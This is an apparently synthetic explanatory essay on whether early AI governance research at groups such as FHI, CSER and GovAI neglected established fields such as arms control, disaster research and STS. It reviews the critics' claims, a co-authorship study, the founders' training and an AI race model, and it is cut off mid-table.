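# Why Early AI Governance Research Was Insular

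## What was early AI governance research, and what would make it insular?

Early AI governance research was the work of a small group of people who, from about 2005 to 2021, studied the institutions, policies and politics of advanced artificial intelligence. Most worried chiefly about catastrophes or very long-term effects, and most had some tie to existential risk research or the effective altruism movement. Critics, including several insiders, have since said that the group neglected older disciplines in which researchers had studied dangerous technologies for decades, and rediscovered part of what those researchers already knew.

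An existential risk usually means a risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of humanity's prospects. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the term its standard definition in 2002. In their history of the field, a chapter of Beard and Hobson (2024), *An Anthology of Global Risk*, SJ Beard and Emile Torres point out that his definition depends more on lost potential than on deaths, so a civilisation that survived but permanently stopped developing would count. Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to do the most good with given money or time. It took shape in Oxford around the philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill, in close contact with Bostrom's colleagues.

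### The organisations

Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford University in 2005, initially for three years; it closed in April 2024. This history of FHI comes from Sandberg (2024), one of its researchers, who warns in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* that his account is neither unbiased nor complete. In its early years, FHI had a director and three salaried researchers, and it mainly studied the ethics of human enhancement. Its focus shifted to AI almost by accident, after Bostrom began a book on existential risk in 2009 and the chapter on AI outgrew the rest. The book became *Superintelligence* (2014), a bestseller about machines that far exceed human intelligence and might escape human control.

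The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Eliezer Yudkowsky founded as the Singularity Institute, was working by the mid-2000s, mostly on the theory of keeping a very capable system under control. It did little work on governance, but it is included here because its people and FHI's met, planned and wrote together. Yudkowsky spoke at FHI's 2008 conference on global catastrophic risk and co-wrote a paper on the ethics of AI with Bostrom.

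Risk scholar Seth Baum founded the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI) in 2011 and tried to connect the study of existential risk with earth-system scientists' work on planetary limits. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) started at Cambridge in 2012, with FHI's administrator, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, as its founding executive director. Its staff have studied volcanoes, climate and engineered organisms alongside AI.

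Larger sums came from Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that began as a partnership between the charity evaluator GiveWell and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz (GiveWell, 2017). It turned to AI safety in 2015. *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security*, the funder's own account by Berger and Oehlsen, describes early grants for academic research, new institutions and the training of future specialists. People in the movement call this kind of deliberate spending field-building. Open Philanthropy became FHI's most important funder, and in November 2025 it took the name Coefficient Giving. It chooses causes by their importance, tractability and neglectedness, three tests that Coefficient Giving (2025) still lists. Neglectedness means how few resources a problem already attracts, and an extra dollar should go further on a more neglected problem.

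AI governance became a named field only in 2017, when Allan Dafoe joined FHI to set up its Governance of AI Program. Sandberg writes that FHI had come to think a technical solution to AI safety might not be enough, because getting people to build and deploy safe systems was a separate set of problems. The Oxford programme grew into the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), which dates its founding to 2018 and also counts a group at Yale as a predecessor. GovAI has been an independent non-profit since 2021. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University in Washington, opened at the end of the 2010s and worked mainly on American policy. Its work included a map of the semiconductor supply chain.

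For most of these sixteen years, AI governance research was a scattering of papers and hardly a field. One of the better known, by Stuart Armstrong, Bostrom and Carl Shulman, modelled a race between AI projects and showed how a winner-takes-all prize could push rivals to favour speed over safety. The pace picked up after 2017. FHI and its partners published a report on malicious uses of AI, Jeffrey Ding's study of China's AI capabilities, and a proposal for a "windfall clause" that would spread the gains from advanced AI widely instead of leaving them with private companies. In 2021 Waqar Zaidi and Dafoe published a study of the Baruch Plan, the failed American proposal of 1946 for international control of atomic energy. That study is plainly arms-control history, so the charge of insularity has at least one exception.

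### Where the group stops

Early AI governance research is easily confused with technical alignment research and AI ethics. Alignment researchers try to build AI systems that do what their designers intend, while governance researchers ask who should be allowed to build those systems, under what rules, and how to enforce them. AI ethics researchers largely study harms that deployed systems already cause, through bias or unaccountable decisions, and their field grew around its own organisations. Belfield (2020), in *Activism by the AI Community*, lists several, from a group on fairness in machine learning in 2014 to the AI Now Institute in 2017. The distinction matters because much of the published evidence on closed networks in this area concerns alignment and ethics. A gap between those two communities is evidence about the surroundings in which governance researchers worked, but only weak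 evidence about whether they read arms control research.

The group's outer boundary is also unclear. *The longtermist AI governance landscape*, an overview posted on the Effective Altruism Forum around the start of 2022, lists CSET, DeepMind and OpenAI among the places doing relevant work. A reader replied that very few people at CSET, and only a minority at the two companies, were motivated by concern for the very long term, whereas most or all were at FHI and in Open Philanthropy's AI team. Any measurement of insularity depends on who is counted. The group includes some of Washington's policy specialists if CSET's staff are counted, but is smaller (the overview's author guessed about sixty people in all) and probably more uniform if they are not.

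### What the established fields had to offer

Critics repeatedly mention six older fields. Specialists in arms control, the study and practice of limiting weapons by agreement, had long experience of how one state can check that another is complying. Technology policy studies how governments fund, steer and restrain new technologies, and its scholars could have shown where licences, standards or liability rules had worked. Specialists in risk regulation, who study how public authorities decide what level of danger to tolerate, had argued for decades over when to act before there is proof of harm.

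Disaster risk reduction, the effort to limit the damage from floods, earthquakes and similar events, had a simple and useful way to divide a catastrophe into hazard, vulnerability and exposure. An earthquake (the hazard) kills mostly where people have put up buildings that collapse (the vulnerability) in places where the ground shakes (the exposure). Hin-Yan Liu, Kristian Cedervall Lauta and Matthijs Maas applied this scheme to existential risk research in a paper that Beard and Hobson reprint, and argued that it reveals remedies that are hard to see in a list of hazards. Futures studies, the systematic study of possible futures, had methods such as horizon scanning, in which specialists from several communities pool and sort early signs of change.

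Science and technology studies (STS) is the social study of how people make, use and govern science and technology. Its case histories describe technologies whose paths depended on interests and choices. These histories are directly relevant to Bostrom's conjecture, influential in the group, that humanity will obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide, unless scientific effort effectively ceases. Someone who accepts the conjecture will look for ways to prepare for a technology, while someone who doubts it may look for ways to do without it.

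### Four signs of insularity

A research group is insular if its members rarely cite, co-write with, hire or publish alongside outsiders. Citations are the easiest of these to measure, by counting the share of references that go to outsiders. Co-authorship is harder to measure because one group can span several institutions. A paper with one author from FHI and one from CSER lists two universities, but both authors may belong to the same group.

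Hiring shows where a group thinks competence lies, but only if the group is free to choose. Sandberg reports that FHI found it nearly impossible to appoint senior people whose home discipline belonged to a faculty other than philosophy, and he blames the university's administrative structure. Another test of insularity is whether a group's work appears where outsiders publish and review. FHI did well on this at first. Its staff produced 40 journal papers between November 2005 and July 2007, partly because they felt strong pressure to write things that other academics would recognise, but much of that output had nothing to do with AI.

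"Low" is also best judged against other groups of similar size and age. Researchers in every speciality cite each other more than they cite anyone else, and those in a young speciality may have to, because nobody else has written on its questions.

Some closure may even help a group that wants influence. Political scientists use the term epistemic community for a network of people who share values, causal beliefs and ways of judging knowledge claims, and who seek to influence policy. Belfield's historical example is the nuclear scientists and strategists who helped bring about the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, and he lists being more cohesive than one's competitors among the conditions for success. He applied the idea to AI researchers and technology workers in general. The governance group fits it only partly. It had the shared beliefs and policy aims, but an epistemic community also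 needs recognised expertise, and it is hard to earn that recognition from people one seldom writes with.

Members of the group saw this tension. *The longtermist AI governance landscape* describes two models of growth. Under the first, the field gains many "aligned people" with the relevant skills. Under the second, which the overview takes from Dafoe and calls the metropolis model, the field builds dense connections to policymakers, social scientists and machine-learning researchers so that it can draw on their knowledge. The models are compatible in principle, but a centre with one job to fill has to choose between them.

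None of the four signs shows what researchers knew. A researcher can read many books on treaty verification without citing any, or cite a dozen after opening only two. Insularity is therefore different from ignorance, and also from reading a field and rejecting it, which is respectable when the researcher gives reasons. All three can leave the same gap in a bibliography, so telling them apart takes other evidence, such as a stated argument against the missing field or a later admission of surprise at finding it. Sandberg's account suggests that people at FHI deliberately gave little weight to credentials, mainstream acceptance and "the normal academic game". But they could reject these academic habits without having evaluated and rejected the findings of arms control or STS.

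He also objects to the ivory tower image, citing parliamentary hearings, demography workshops, insurance conferences and a steady flow of journalism. Much of this was contact with audiences, and a group can have plenty of that but little contact with rival experts. The partial exception is a project with the reinsurance company Amlin, from 2013 to 2016, on whether insurers create a new risk by all relying on the same catastrophe models. The subject was close to the core of risk research, but FHI judged it a poor fit with its interests and handed it to another Oxford institute.

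### The proposed explanations

Suppose the charge is at least partly true. Four causes are on offer:

1. The founders came mainly from philosophy, economics, mathematics and computer science, and went on reading what those disciplines had taught them to read.
2. One large funder and an overlapping social network rewarded work that insiders valued, and gave researchers little reason to win over anyone else.
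3. Much of the work came out on forums or as institute reports, which a research centre issues itself without a journal's external review, so no outside referee asked about the missing literature.
4. Researchers who thought time was short, and who looked for neglected problems, saw a long literature review as a poor use of their effort.

The two main rivals shift the responsibility:

5. The group was so small that it could not have kept up ties with six other fields, and any group of that size would look inward on the same measures.
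6. The established fields took little interest in advanced AI, so there were few outsiders to cite, hire or write with.

These explanations are hard to separate because most of the conditions they name began to affect the group within a few years of each other. *Superintelligence* came out in 2014, Open Philanthropy began its AI grants in 2015 and estimated in 2016 that there was at least a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2036, and the governance programme opened in 2017. A hypothetical researcher who joined the programme in 2018 might have had a philosophy degree, a salary from Open Philanthropy, friends in effective altruism, a first publication as an institute report and a belief that the decisive years were close. If her report cited nothing on arms control, all six explanations would predict that, and a hundred more reports by colleagues in the same position would not help to choose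 between them.

The causes also reinforce one another. A funder that looks for neglected problems will tend to find topics that few scholars work on, and so will support small groups with few colleagues elsewhere. Indifference from outside could also have produced some of the conditions that critics blame for the insularity. Sandberg recalls that academic funders preferred research with a track record and a clear disciplinary home, and FHI had neither when it started. A group in that position turns to private donors and publishes its own reports, and a later observer may mistake these for the cause of its insularity.

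Cases where one condition holds and another does not would help separate the explanations, and a few exist. In its first decade, FHI was already full of philosophers but got most of its money from the Oxford Martin School, an interdisciplinary body within the university. If FHI's researchers ignored the established fields then, Open Philanthropy cannot have started the habit. A risk scholar led GCRI. CSET shared the large funder but mostly not the long-term outlook. However, these organisations differ from one another in several ways at once, and half a dozen research organisations is a small sample for testing six explanations.

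## How little did it draw on established fields?

The fullest statement of this criticism came in January 2023, when about ten effective altruists, most of whom worked on existential risk, posted *Doing EA Better* on the Effective Altruism Forum, the movement's main discussion site. They stayed anonymous because they feared for their careers and funding. The post ran to more than 20,000 words and covered everything from voting rules to billionaire donors. They also complained that the movement had almost entirely ignored disaster risk reduction, futures studies and STS. They wrote that it had tried to work out its own methods from first principles, and that specialists would consider many of its standard positions decades out of date.

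The contributors also wrote of these fields that "we simply never engaged with them in the first place", ruling out the most charitable explanation, that effective altruists had read them and found good reasons to reject them. The contributors had spent years in the movement, so their testimony carries some weight. But they did not count references, and many of them had backgrounds in the humanities and social sciences, so they were partly arguing for their own subjects.

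The post covers existential risk work in general, of which AI governance was only one part. Its lists of neglected fields leave out arms control, technology policy and risk regulation. Nathaniel Cooke makes the same complaint in a guide to how risk scholars think about disasters, and adds safety science and risk analysis to the neglected fields, but not arms control.

### Hazard and vulnerability

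*Doing EA Better* supports the charge with two worked examples, one of which concerns the distinction between hazard and vulnerability in disaster research. It says that effective altruists listed hazards, estimated the chance that each would cause an existential catastrophe within some period, and worked on each separately. Disaster researchers had abandoned this approach decades earlier, it says, because a less vulnerable society is safer from many hazards at once, including some that nobody has foreseen. It also describes a young effective altruist with a background in disaster risk reduction whom others in the movement repeatedly advised to leave that field for AI alignment.

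Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp's *Democratising Risk* (2021) had already made the same criticism in more detail. Both were insiders, Cremer at FHI and Kemp at CSER. They mainly criticised what they called the techno-utopian approach, the belief that a technologically mature civilisation could contain enormous value and that failing to reach it would itself be an existential catastrophe. They argued that its best-known texts equate risk with hazard. By contrast, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change assesses hazards together with vulnerabilities, exposures and response risks, the dangers that countermeasures create.

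One of their examples shows how listing hazards and scoring each one separately can miss a danger that comes from their combination. Spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere could offset some global warming, and it does not look like a global catastrophe in itself. But if a war, a solar flare or a large eruption knocked out the spraying system for a long time while it was masking a lot of warming, temperatures would rise very fast, with probably catastrophic effects.

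The scheme is easy to apply to AI, although Cremer and Kemp do not work through an AI example. If the hazard is a system that can break into computers, the exposure is the number of hospitals and power grids it can reach, and the vulnerability is their outdated software and lack of manual backups. The response risk might be that a government takes sweeping surveillance powers to prevent misuse. Cremer and Kemp raise this last worry about Bostrom's "vulnerable world hypothesis", in which he considers extreme surveillance and policing as a defence against catastrophic technologies.

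It is debatable how far the lesson from disaster research applies to AI. Disaster researchers concentrate on vulnerability partly because nobody can prevent an earthquake, whereas companies build AI systems and governments could stop them. Governance researchers who study the hazard may therefore be working on the part that people can most easily change. But this defence fails for anyone who believes dangerous technologies will arrive whatever governments do. On that view, AI is much more like an earthquake, and preparing society for it should matter more.

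Cremer and Kemp found in the main texts a belief, or something close to it, that the technology could not be stopped. They suggest that this led researchers to neglect exposure, since there seems little point in limiting contact with a technology that is coming anyway. But if a technology can't be stopped, there is at least as much reason to limit exposure to it, just as people who can't stop a flood build on higher ground. The group favoured differential technological development as a compromise, which means speeding up protective technologies and slowing down dangerous ones so that they arrive in a safer order. Cremer and Kemp object that nobody had explained why such fine adjustment would be easier than a ban.

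The idea of vulnerability had reached the group by 2018. Liu, Lauta and Maas published their paper on it that year, and Shahar Avin and colleagues sorted catastrophes by the critical system under threat, how the harm spreads and the failure to prevent it. Cremer and Kemp complain that few people used either paper. In May 2021, Google Scholar listed 24 citations for Liu and colleagues, compared with 1,046 for Bostrom's two main papers on existential risk combined.

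They call this comparison imperfect, because Bostrom's papers date from 2002 and 2013 and have had longer to collect citations. Per year since publication, the newer paper has roughly 8 citations and Bostrom's papers average 39 each. The gap is still large, but a new framework that competes with a field's founding definition would probably struggle in any discipline.

*Doing EA Better* mentions other exceptions. FHI's Anders Sandberg had worked with Len Fisher on catastrophic threats as complex adaptive networks, and Lara Mani, Asaf Tzachor and Paul Cole had studied how the effects of volcanic eruptions cascade. But it says that even effective altruists with a keen interest in the subject quite often did not know its main papers and authors, because most of the movement's reading lists included hardly any academic work except that of senior FHI researchers. This narrows the complaint from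 what the whole group wrote to what newcomers read.

### Forecasting and foresight

The other worked example concerns prediction. The contributors write that futures scholars recognised in the 1960s and 1970s that numerical forecasts have deep limitations over long periods and for rare, extreme events. These scholars now supplement or replace forecasts with foresight methods such as scenario planning and wargaming, which explore a range of possible futures without making firm predictions. Existential risk researchers kept relying on forecasts, and few effective altruists seemed to know that futures studies existed.

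The two approaches would lead to different research on AI policy. Someone who reasons from forecasts, such as Open Philanthropy's 2016 estimate for transformative AI, multiplies the probabilities by the stakes and picks the action with the highest expected value. In robust decision-making, planners simulate many futures and look for a policy that performs acceptably in most of them. They might ask whether a licensing law would still make sense if the technology arrived in ten years, in fifty or never.

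The contributors cite this method's use in the Colorado River Basin and in the Dutch "Room for the River" programme. Those cases show that governments can use it to manage water, where they have long records to feed into simulations. The cases are weaker evidence that it would improve decisions about a technology nobody has built.

Effective altruists borrowed the concept of cluelessness from academic philosophy, which was not one of the fields their critics had in mind. James Lenman had used the term in 2000 in an argument against consequentialism. The concept can look like a reinvention because, as the contributors observe in a footnote that credits effective altruists with developing it, it is remarkably similar to what planners call deep uncertainty. Planners use that term when the people involved do not know, or cannot agree on, how actions lead to consequences, how likely the outcomes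 are or which outcomes matter.

People in the group also questioned the forecasts themselves. In 2020, Beard, Rowe and Fox reviewed the methods for quantifying existential risk. According to *Doing EA Better*, they found that every method was limited or flawed and that the most popular ones were the least rigorous.

The contributors are most confident about foresight when they discuss FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange that was one of the movement's main sources of money until it collapsed in November 2022. They say people could easily have seen how exposed the movement was by doing a simple exercise: imagining a bad outcome and working back to its causes. They may be right, but they made the claim after the collapse. One commenter also pointed out that without FTX's money, the movement would not have had more to spend on research.

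### Technological determinism

Science and technology studies (STS) gets less space in both critiques, but it bears more directly on governance. The dispute is about technological determinism, the view that technology follows its own path and society has to adapt. *Doing EA Better* says that most work on the long-term future assumes this view, while most STS scholars reject it. Cremer and Kemp find that key texts describe stopping or regulating technological progress as very difficult, undesirable or impossible. Researchers who accept this view will write about how to build AI safely, and rarely about whether to build it.

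One of the cases Cremer and Kemp cite to show that societies can refuse a technology comes from arms control. During the Vietnam War, the United States tried to lengthen the monsoon to disrupt enemy supply lines. A 1976 treaty prohibited the hostile use of such techniques and, according to Cremer and Kemp, seems to have curtailed further research. They also argue that people do not always adopt the more efficient technology. Early in the industrial revolution, water mills were more reliable and efficient than coal-fired steam engines, but owners preferred steam because they could put the engines in towns, where many people were desperate for work. Cremer and Kemp also consider existential risk researchers inconsistent determinists, because these researchers were often willing to stop or delay dangerous research in biology.

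But at least one early governance researcher knew this literature well. In 2015, two years before he set up the Oxford programme, Dafoe published a paper on technological determinism in *Science, Technology, & Human Values*, a leading STS journal. He argued that determinists and their opponents, who stress human interests and choices, can both be right at different scales. He thought that over long periods, military and economic competition pushes societies towards technologies that give them an advantage. Cremer and Kemp call this theory, military-economic adaptationism, more sophisticated than Bostrom's, but they think it has too many exceptions to rely on.

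The founder of the governance programme had read STS, argued with it in an STS journal and kept a qualified form of determinism. *Doing EA Better* claims that the movement seems never to have explored any alternative to determinism, which is wrong in his case. But this doesn't show that his colleagues had read the STS scholars he was answering, and one paper is weak evidence that a whole group engaged with a field.

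### Which experts?

The most detailed reply to *Doing EA Better* came from John Halstead, who had researched climate change as an effective altruist, and the contributors answered him point by point. They conceded that they had overstated their claim that diversity "along essentially all dimensions" makes a group reason better. They had also complained that differential technological development had received little peer review. When Halstead pointed out that Bostrom's articles on it were peer reviewed, they replied that they had only denied "significant amounts" of rigorous review, which is a weaker complaint.

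Halstead's best objection was that the contributors deferred to experts only when it suited them. They had criticised the movement for ignoring earth-system scientists such as Johan Rockström and Tim Lenton, who consider climate change a possible threat to humanity's existence. Halstead answered that his less alarming view agreed with climate economists, who also work in an established field and are the ones who try to add up the total costs. The models he cited all projected higher incomes per person in 2100 than today, even with climate change. The contributors replied that such models fail in the extreme cases that existential risk researchers study, where one disaster sets off another.

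Economic models may well miss cascading failures, but nobody can follow "the experts" when the experts disagree, and anyone who overrules the economists is doing what effective altruists are accused of doing. Halstead similarly complained that Cremer and Kemp criticised philosophers for straying outside their expertise, then dismissed total utilitarianism and expected utility theory in about a page each.

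But Halstead did not claim that the movement had read disaster research, futures studies or STS. Another commenter, who thought the proposed reforms would turn effective altruism into one more left-wing organisation, agreed that the movement should reinvent less and use more outside expertise. The central complaint therefore met little resistance in the comments, though this is weak evidence that it is true.

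### A measured gap between safety and ethics

The largest study in this area covers researchers in fields close to AI governance. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, studied who wrote with whom at twelve conferences on machine learning, language processing, and AI ethics and safety from 2020 to 2025. They started with 102,329 papers, kept those that matched at least one of 216 keywords, and had a language model discard papers that were mainly about something else. This left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors. They then dropped every author with only one paper in the set, which left 4,564 people.

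The study's main measure was homophily, the share of ties in a network that join members of the same category. Two people had a tie if they had written at least one paper together. Overall homophily was 83.1%, compared with 73.5% for safety researchers and 68.2% for ethics researchers. The overall figure can be higher than both of the others because a tie between a safety researcher and an ethics researcher counts once in the total but lowers the figure for each community. For example, 277 ties within safety and 214 within ethics for every 100 between them would reproduce all three percentages. With that split, random pairing would give a homophily of about 51%, so the separation between the communities would be large on this measure.

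That arithmetic has only two categories, but Roytburg and Miller used three. They classed 51% of the 4,564 authors as "mixed" because their papers matched keywords from both lists, and they do not explain how these authors entered the overall figure. The calculation must include ties that involve mixed authors, because without them homophily would be 100%. By definition, a pure safety author has written only safety papers, so anyone who co-wrote one of them has at least one safety paper and cannot be a pure ethics author. Roytburg and Miller may have assigned mixed authors to one side or the other, or they may have kept them as a third group and counted ties within it as ties between similar people. In either case, the 83.1% is not a clean measure of the distance between people who work only on safety and people who work only on ethics.

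The same definitions also inflate the result. When two people write a paper together, its keywords count towards both their labels, so they are more likely to get the same one. Roytburg and Miller tested their findings by shuffling the labels among authors and by rewiring the ties at random. Neither test corrects for this, because both break the link between a joint paper and the labels it helps to produce.

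Their other results are less dramatic than their main finding. About 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs were connected within five co-authorship steps, compared with 21.5% when the labels were shuffled. But only 15.0% of pairs within ethics were connected that closely, so ethics researchers were slightly closer to safety researchers than to one another. The best-connected 1% of authors lay on 58.0% of the shortest paths between the two communities. The figure was still 52.9% with shuffled labels, so most of this concentration comes from the network having a few very prolific authors, as many networks do.

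Even without flaws, this study would provide little evidence about early AI governance research. Only two of its six years fall before the end of 2021, and it covers technical conferences but not journals, preprints or the reports of companies and research centres. It also measures co-authorship, and Roytburg and Miller acknowledge that people can learn from a field without writing with anyone in it. Its keywords divide governance topics between ethics and safety. "AI governance" is on the ethics list, while "AI arms race" and "existential risk" are on the safety list, so a paper on governing an arms race would probably count as mixed.

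Most importantly, they compared AI safety with AI ethics, not AI governance with arms control. But they trace AI ethics partly to science and technology studies, so their results are weak, indirect evidence that people near the governance group had little contact with that field.

### History as a source of cases

Governance researchers did look outside their own group when they wanted historical precedents. Dafoe wrote the study of the Baruch Plan with Zaidi, a historian of technology. MIRI had earlier commissioned two historical case studies, which Katja Grace published in 2015. One was about the physicist Leo Szilard, who tried in the 1930s to keep research on nuclear chain reactions secret from Germany. The other was about the Asilomar conference of 1975, where biologists agreed on safety rules for experiments with recombinant DNA. Both dealt with whether scientists can restrain their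 own dangerous work, a question that AI researchers might also face.

Jade Leung, of the Oxford governance group, went further in her 2019 doctoral thesis. She compared how the state, companies and researchers had struggled for control over aerospace technology, biotechnology and cryptography in the United States, and drew lessons for AI. This is close to what a technology policy scholar would do. The 2018 report on malicious uses of AI also involved outsiders. Its 26 authors came from 14 institutions, including the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group. The report recommended that AI researchers borrow methods from computer security, which had longer experience with knowledge that can both protect and harm.

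In these works, the group used older technologies as a source of cases and preferred those in which a few scientists or officials made momentous decisions. Studying such cases is different from adopting another field's methods or working with its specialists. A researcher can learn a lot about the Baruch Plan from archives and published histories without talking to a treaty inspector, and can study Asilomar without engaging with what STS scholars have written about who was absent.

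The reference lists of the early texts would be a more direct test. Dafoe's 2018 research agenda, which divided the subject into the technical landscape, the politics of AI and ideal governance, shaped what the Oxford group worked on. Sorting its references and those of the malicious use report by discipline would show how much the group's central documents drew on each established field. Neither the critics nor Roytburg and Miller made such a count, so a verdict has to rest on individual works and testimony, and a count could change it.

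On that evidence, the charge is too strong for arms control and technology policy. The group used the history of both, although these works don't show regular collaboration with specialists who had negotiated or verified treaties. The charge fits disaster risk reduction and futures studies much better. A few people at the edge of the group brought in ideas about vulnerability, but few others took them up, and forecasts remained the usual way to think about the future. STS falls in between, because Dafoe had engaged with it seriously but the wider movement mostly had not. Risk regulation is the hardest to judge, because the critics barely mention it and none of these historical studies is mainly about it.

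## Did training in philosophy and economics narrow what the founders read?

One proposed reason the group neglected some established fields is that its founders kept reading what their degrees had taught them to read.

Training could narrow what people read in several ways. Students learn which questions count as good ones. A moral philosopher might ask what we owe to people who do not exist yet, and an economist might ask what a company will do under a new tax, but neither is likely to ask how an inspector finds a hidden warhead. Students also learn which omissions are embarrassing. If a political scientist writes about treaties and leaves out the main work on verification, a referee will probably complain, whereas a philosopher's colleagues won't notice the same omission.

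Most importantly, students learn whether they can make an argument without surveying earlier work. Philosophers can publish a thought experiment, and economists a model, on a subject they have read little about, because their colleagues mainly check the reasoning. Historians have to read more, because their colleagues check the sources. These habits cause few problems while people stay in their own discipline and share its background, but they matter more when a group takes up a new subject and none of its members knows the older literature.

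Training in philosophy and economics could explain the insularity only if most of the founders came from those disciplines and scholars in them cite outsiders less than other scholars do, and both of these are only partly true.

### What the founders had studied

Public biographies usually describe the training of eleven early figures as follows. The broad subjects are more reliable than the details. Each date marks an early post or publication, so several people will have started earlier.

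| Person | Main training | Early post or publication |
|---|---|---|
| Eliezer Yudkowsky | Self-taught, no degree | Founder of MIRI, active by the mid-2000s |
| Nick Bostrom | Philosophy, with some physics and neuroscience | Founded FHI, 2005 |
| Seth Baum | Engineering, then geography | Founded GCRI, 2011 |
| Stuart Armstrong | Mathematics | Paper on controlling a confined AI, 2012 |
| Anders Sandberg | Computational neuroscience | Co-author of the same paper, 2012 |
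| Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh | Genetics | Executive director of CSER, 2012 |
| Carl Shulman | Philosophy, with some law | Co-author of a model of an AI race, 2013 |
| Miles Brundage | Science and technology studies | Chapter on AI and responsible innovation, 2016 |
| Allan Dafoe | Political science | Joined FHI, 2017 |
| Ben Garfinkel | Physics, mathematics and philosophy, then international relations | Co-author of the malicious use report, 2018 |
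| Jade Leung | Engineering, then a doctorate on the politics of new technologies | Thesis, 2019 |

Only two of the seven people active before 2016 were mainly philosophers, and none was an economist, although the economist Robin Hanson was an associate of FHI. Philosophy had more influence than philosophers' share of the group, because Bostrom led FHI and the university made it hard to appoint senior people from other faculties. "Economics" describes how some of the group argued, using models and expected values, better than it describes what they had studied.

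From 2016 the label fits even less well. A political scientist led the governance programme, and two of his best-known younger colleagues wrote doctorates on international politics or technology. Brundage had trained in STS at Arizona State University. His 2016 book chapter, *Artificial Intelligence and Responsible Innovation*, applied to AI an approach from that field, under which researchers should anticipate the effects of their work, question their own assumptions, involve the public and change course in response. He was later first author of the 2018 report on malicious uses of AI, so someone trained in STS was close to the centre of the group.

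If training matters, the group's reading should have widened as the four newcomers arrived, and it partly did. Most of its historical work on arms control and technology policy dates from after 2017. But the group continued to read little disaster research or futures studies, fields in which none of the newcomers had trained. This match between what people had studied and what they read is the best evidence that training shaped the group's reading.

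There are exceptions, however. Katja Grace wrote her historical case studies for MIRI before the political scientists came. Baum, who worked at another organisation, had trained in geography, which has a long tradition of research on natural hazards. He had worked in the field since 2011, but most of the group still did not take up disaster research. The political scientists also arrived at the same time as more money and a new research programme, so their training may explain only part of the change.

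### How far economists and philosophers cite outsiders

For most of the twentieth century, economists read mostly other economists. Fourcade, Ollion and Algan (2014), in *The Superiority of Economists*, quote an estimate that 81% of citations in economics in 1997 were to other work in the discipline, compared with 59% in political science, 53% in anthropology and 52% in sociology.

Their own count covers the main American journal of each discipline from 2000 to 2009. In the *American Political Science Review*, 4.1% of references went to the top 25 economics journals. In the *American Economic Review*, 0.8% went to the top 25 political science journals and 0.3% to the top 25 in sociology. The count leaves out books, so the disciplines probably drew on each other somewhat more than these figures show.

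Fourcade and colleagues trace economists' insularity partly to what they accept as an argument. An eminent economist told Fourcade that economists had to derive behaviour from strict maximisation and were not allowed to argue by example. By that standard, a history of the Baruch Plan would count only as an anecdote. In a 2006 survey, 57% of economists disagreed that interdisciplinary knowledge is generally better than knowledge from a single discipline, compared with 28% of political scientists, though only about 44 economists replied.

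Economics became less insular during the years when AI governance research was taking shape. Angrist and colleagues (2020), in *Inside Job or Deep Impact?*, found that economists were increasingly likely to cite other social sciences. Truc, Santerre and colleagues (2023), in *The Interdisciplinarity of Economics*, examined thousands of journals and found that the share of economists' citations that went to other fields rose from 25% in 2000 to 46% in 2018, close to the 47% for the main social sciences together. Management by then had the lowest share of them, at 37%. However, Truc and colleagues found that the most influential economics journals had contributed little to the change, and those journals set the standard for students.

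*The Insularity of Anglophone Philosophy* (Schwitzgebel, Huang and colleagues, 2017) examined 93 articles from twelve leading English-language journals and found that 97% of their 3,556 references were to works first written in English. This is good evidence that philosophers who write in English ignore those who write in Chinese or Spanish. It doesn't show whether they ignore other disciplines, because the study measured the language of the cited works, not their field.

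Chi and Conix (2022), in *Measuring the Isolation of Research Topics in Philosophy*, did measure discipline. They took 2,369 papers on 17 topics, published from 2000 to 2017, and calculated what share of the references went to other philosophy:

| Area | References to philosophy |
|---|---|
| Language, knowledge, mind and metaphysics | 93% |
| General questions about value | 80% |
| Philosophy of science | 34% |
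| Applied questions about value, such as abortion and animal rights | 30% |

These percentages cover only about a quarter of the references, because the rest were to works outside the index that Chi and Conix used. Non-philosophers also wrote some of the papers on applied topics, publishing them in their own journals, which makes philosophers look more outward-looking than they are. Even so, the differences between the areas are very large. Whether a philosophy degree leads to narrow reading therefore depends a lot on the kind of philosophy.

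Existential risk researchers worked on both abstract and applied problems. How to value future generations is an abstract question, and a philosopher can make progress on it with little help from other fields. How to govern a technology is much more like the applied topics, where most references go to other disciplines. People who brought the habits of abstract philosophy to the second question would probably read too little. Without a count of the founders' references, it is harder to say whether they did.

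### A race between AI teams

The 2013 paper by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman is a good example of an argument that doesn't need a survey of earlier work. It also shows how close the group was. According to MIRI, Shulman contributed to the paper while he was a research fellow there, and FHI published it as a report.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s finishes first, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

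A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is its enmity towards the rival. It does not care who wins if e is 0, and finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster if e is 1. A high μ means skill matters much more than taking risks.

They then look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team can gain by changing only its own. In the simplest case, no team knows anybody's capability, including its own, so all of them choose the same s and each wins with probability 1/n. If one team cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by about ε/μ, and winning is worth s × e more to it than losing. But the cut also makes disaster more likely in the cases where the team would have won anyway, which lowers its expected payoff by ε/n. The gain and the loss balance when s = μ/(en). If μ is at least as large as en, the teams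 choose complete safety.

More teams or more enmity therefore mean fewer precautions, as one would expect. The surprise comes when the teams learn more. For two teams and μ = 1.5, the formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

| What the teams know | Enmity 1 | Enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 25% | 0% |
| Only their own capability | 50% | 33% |
| Everybody's capability | 52% | 30% |

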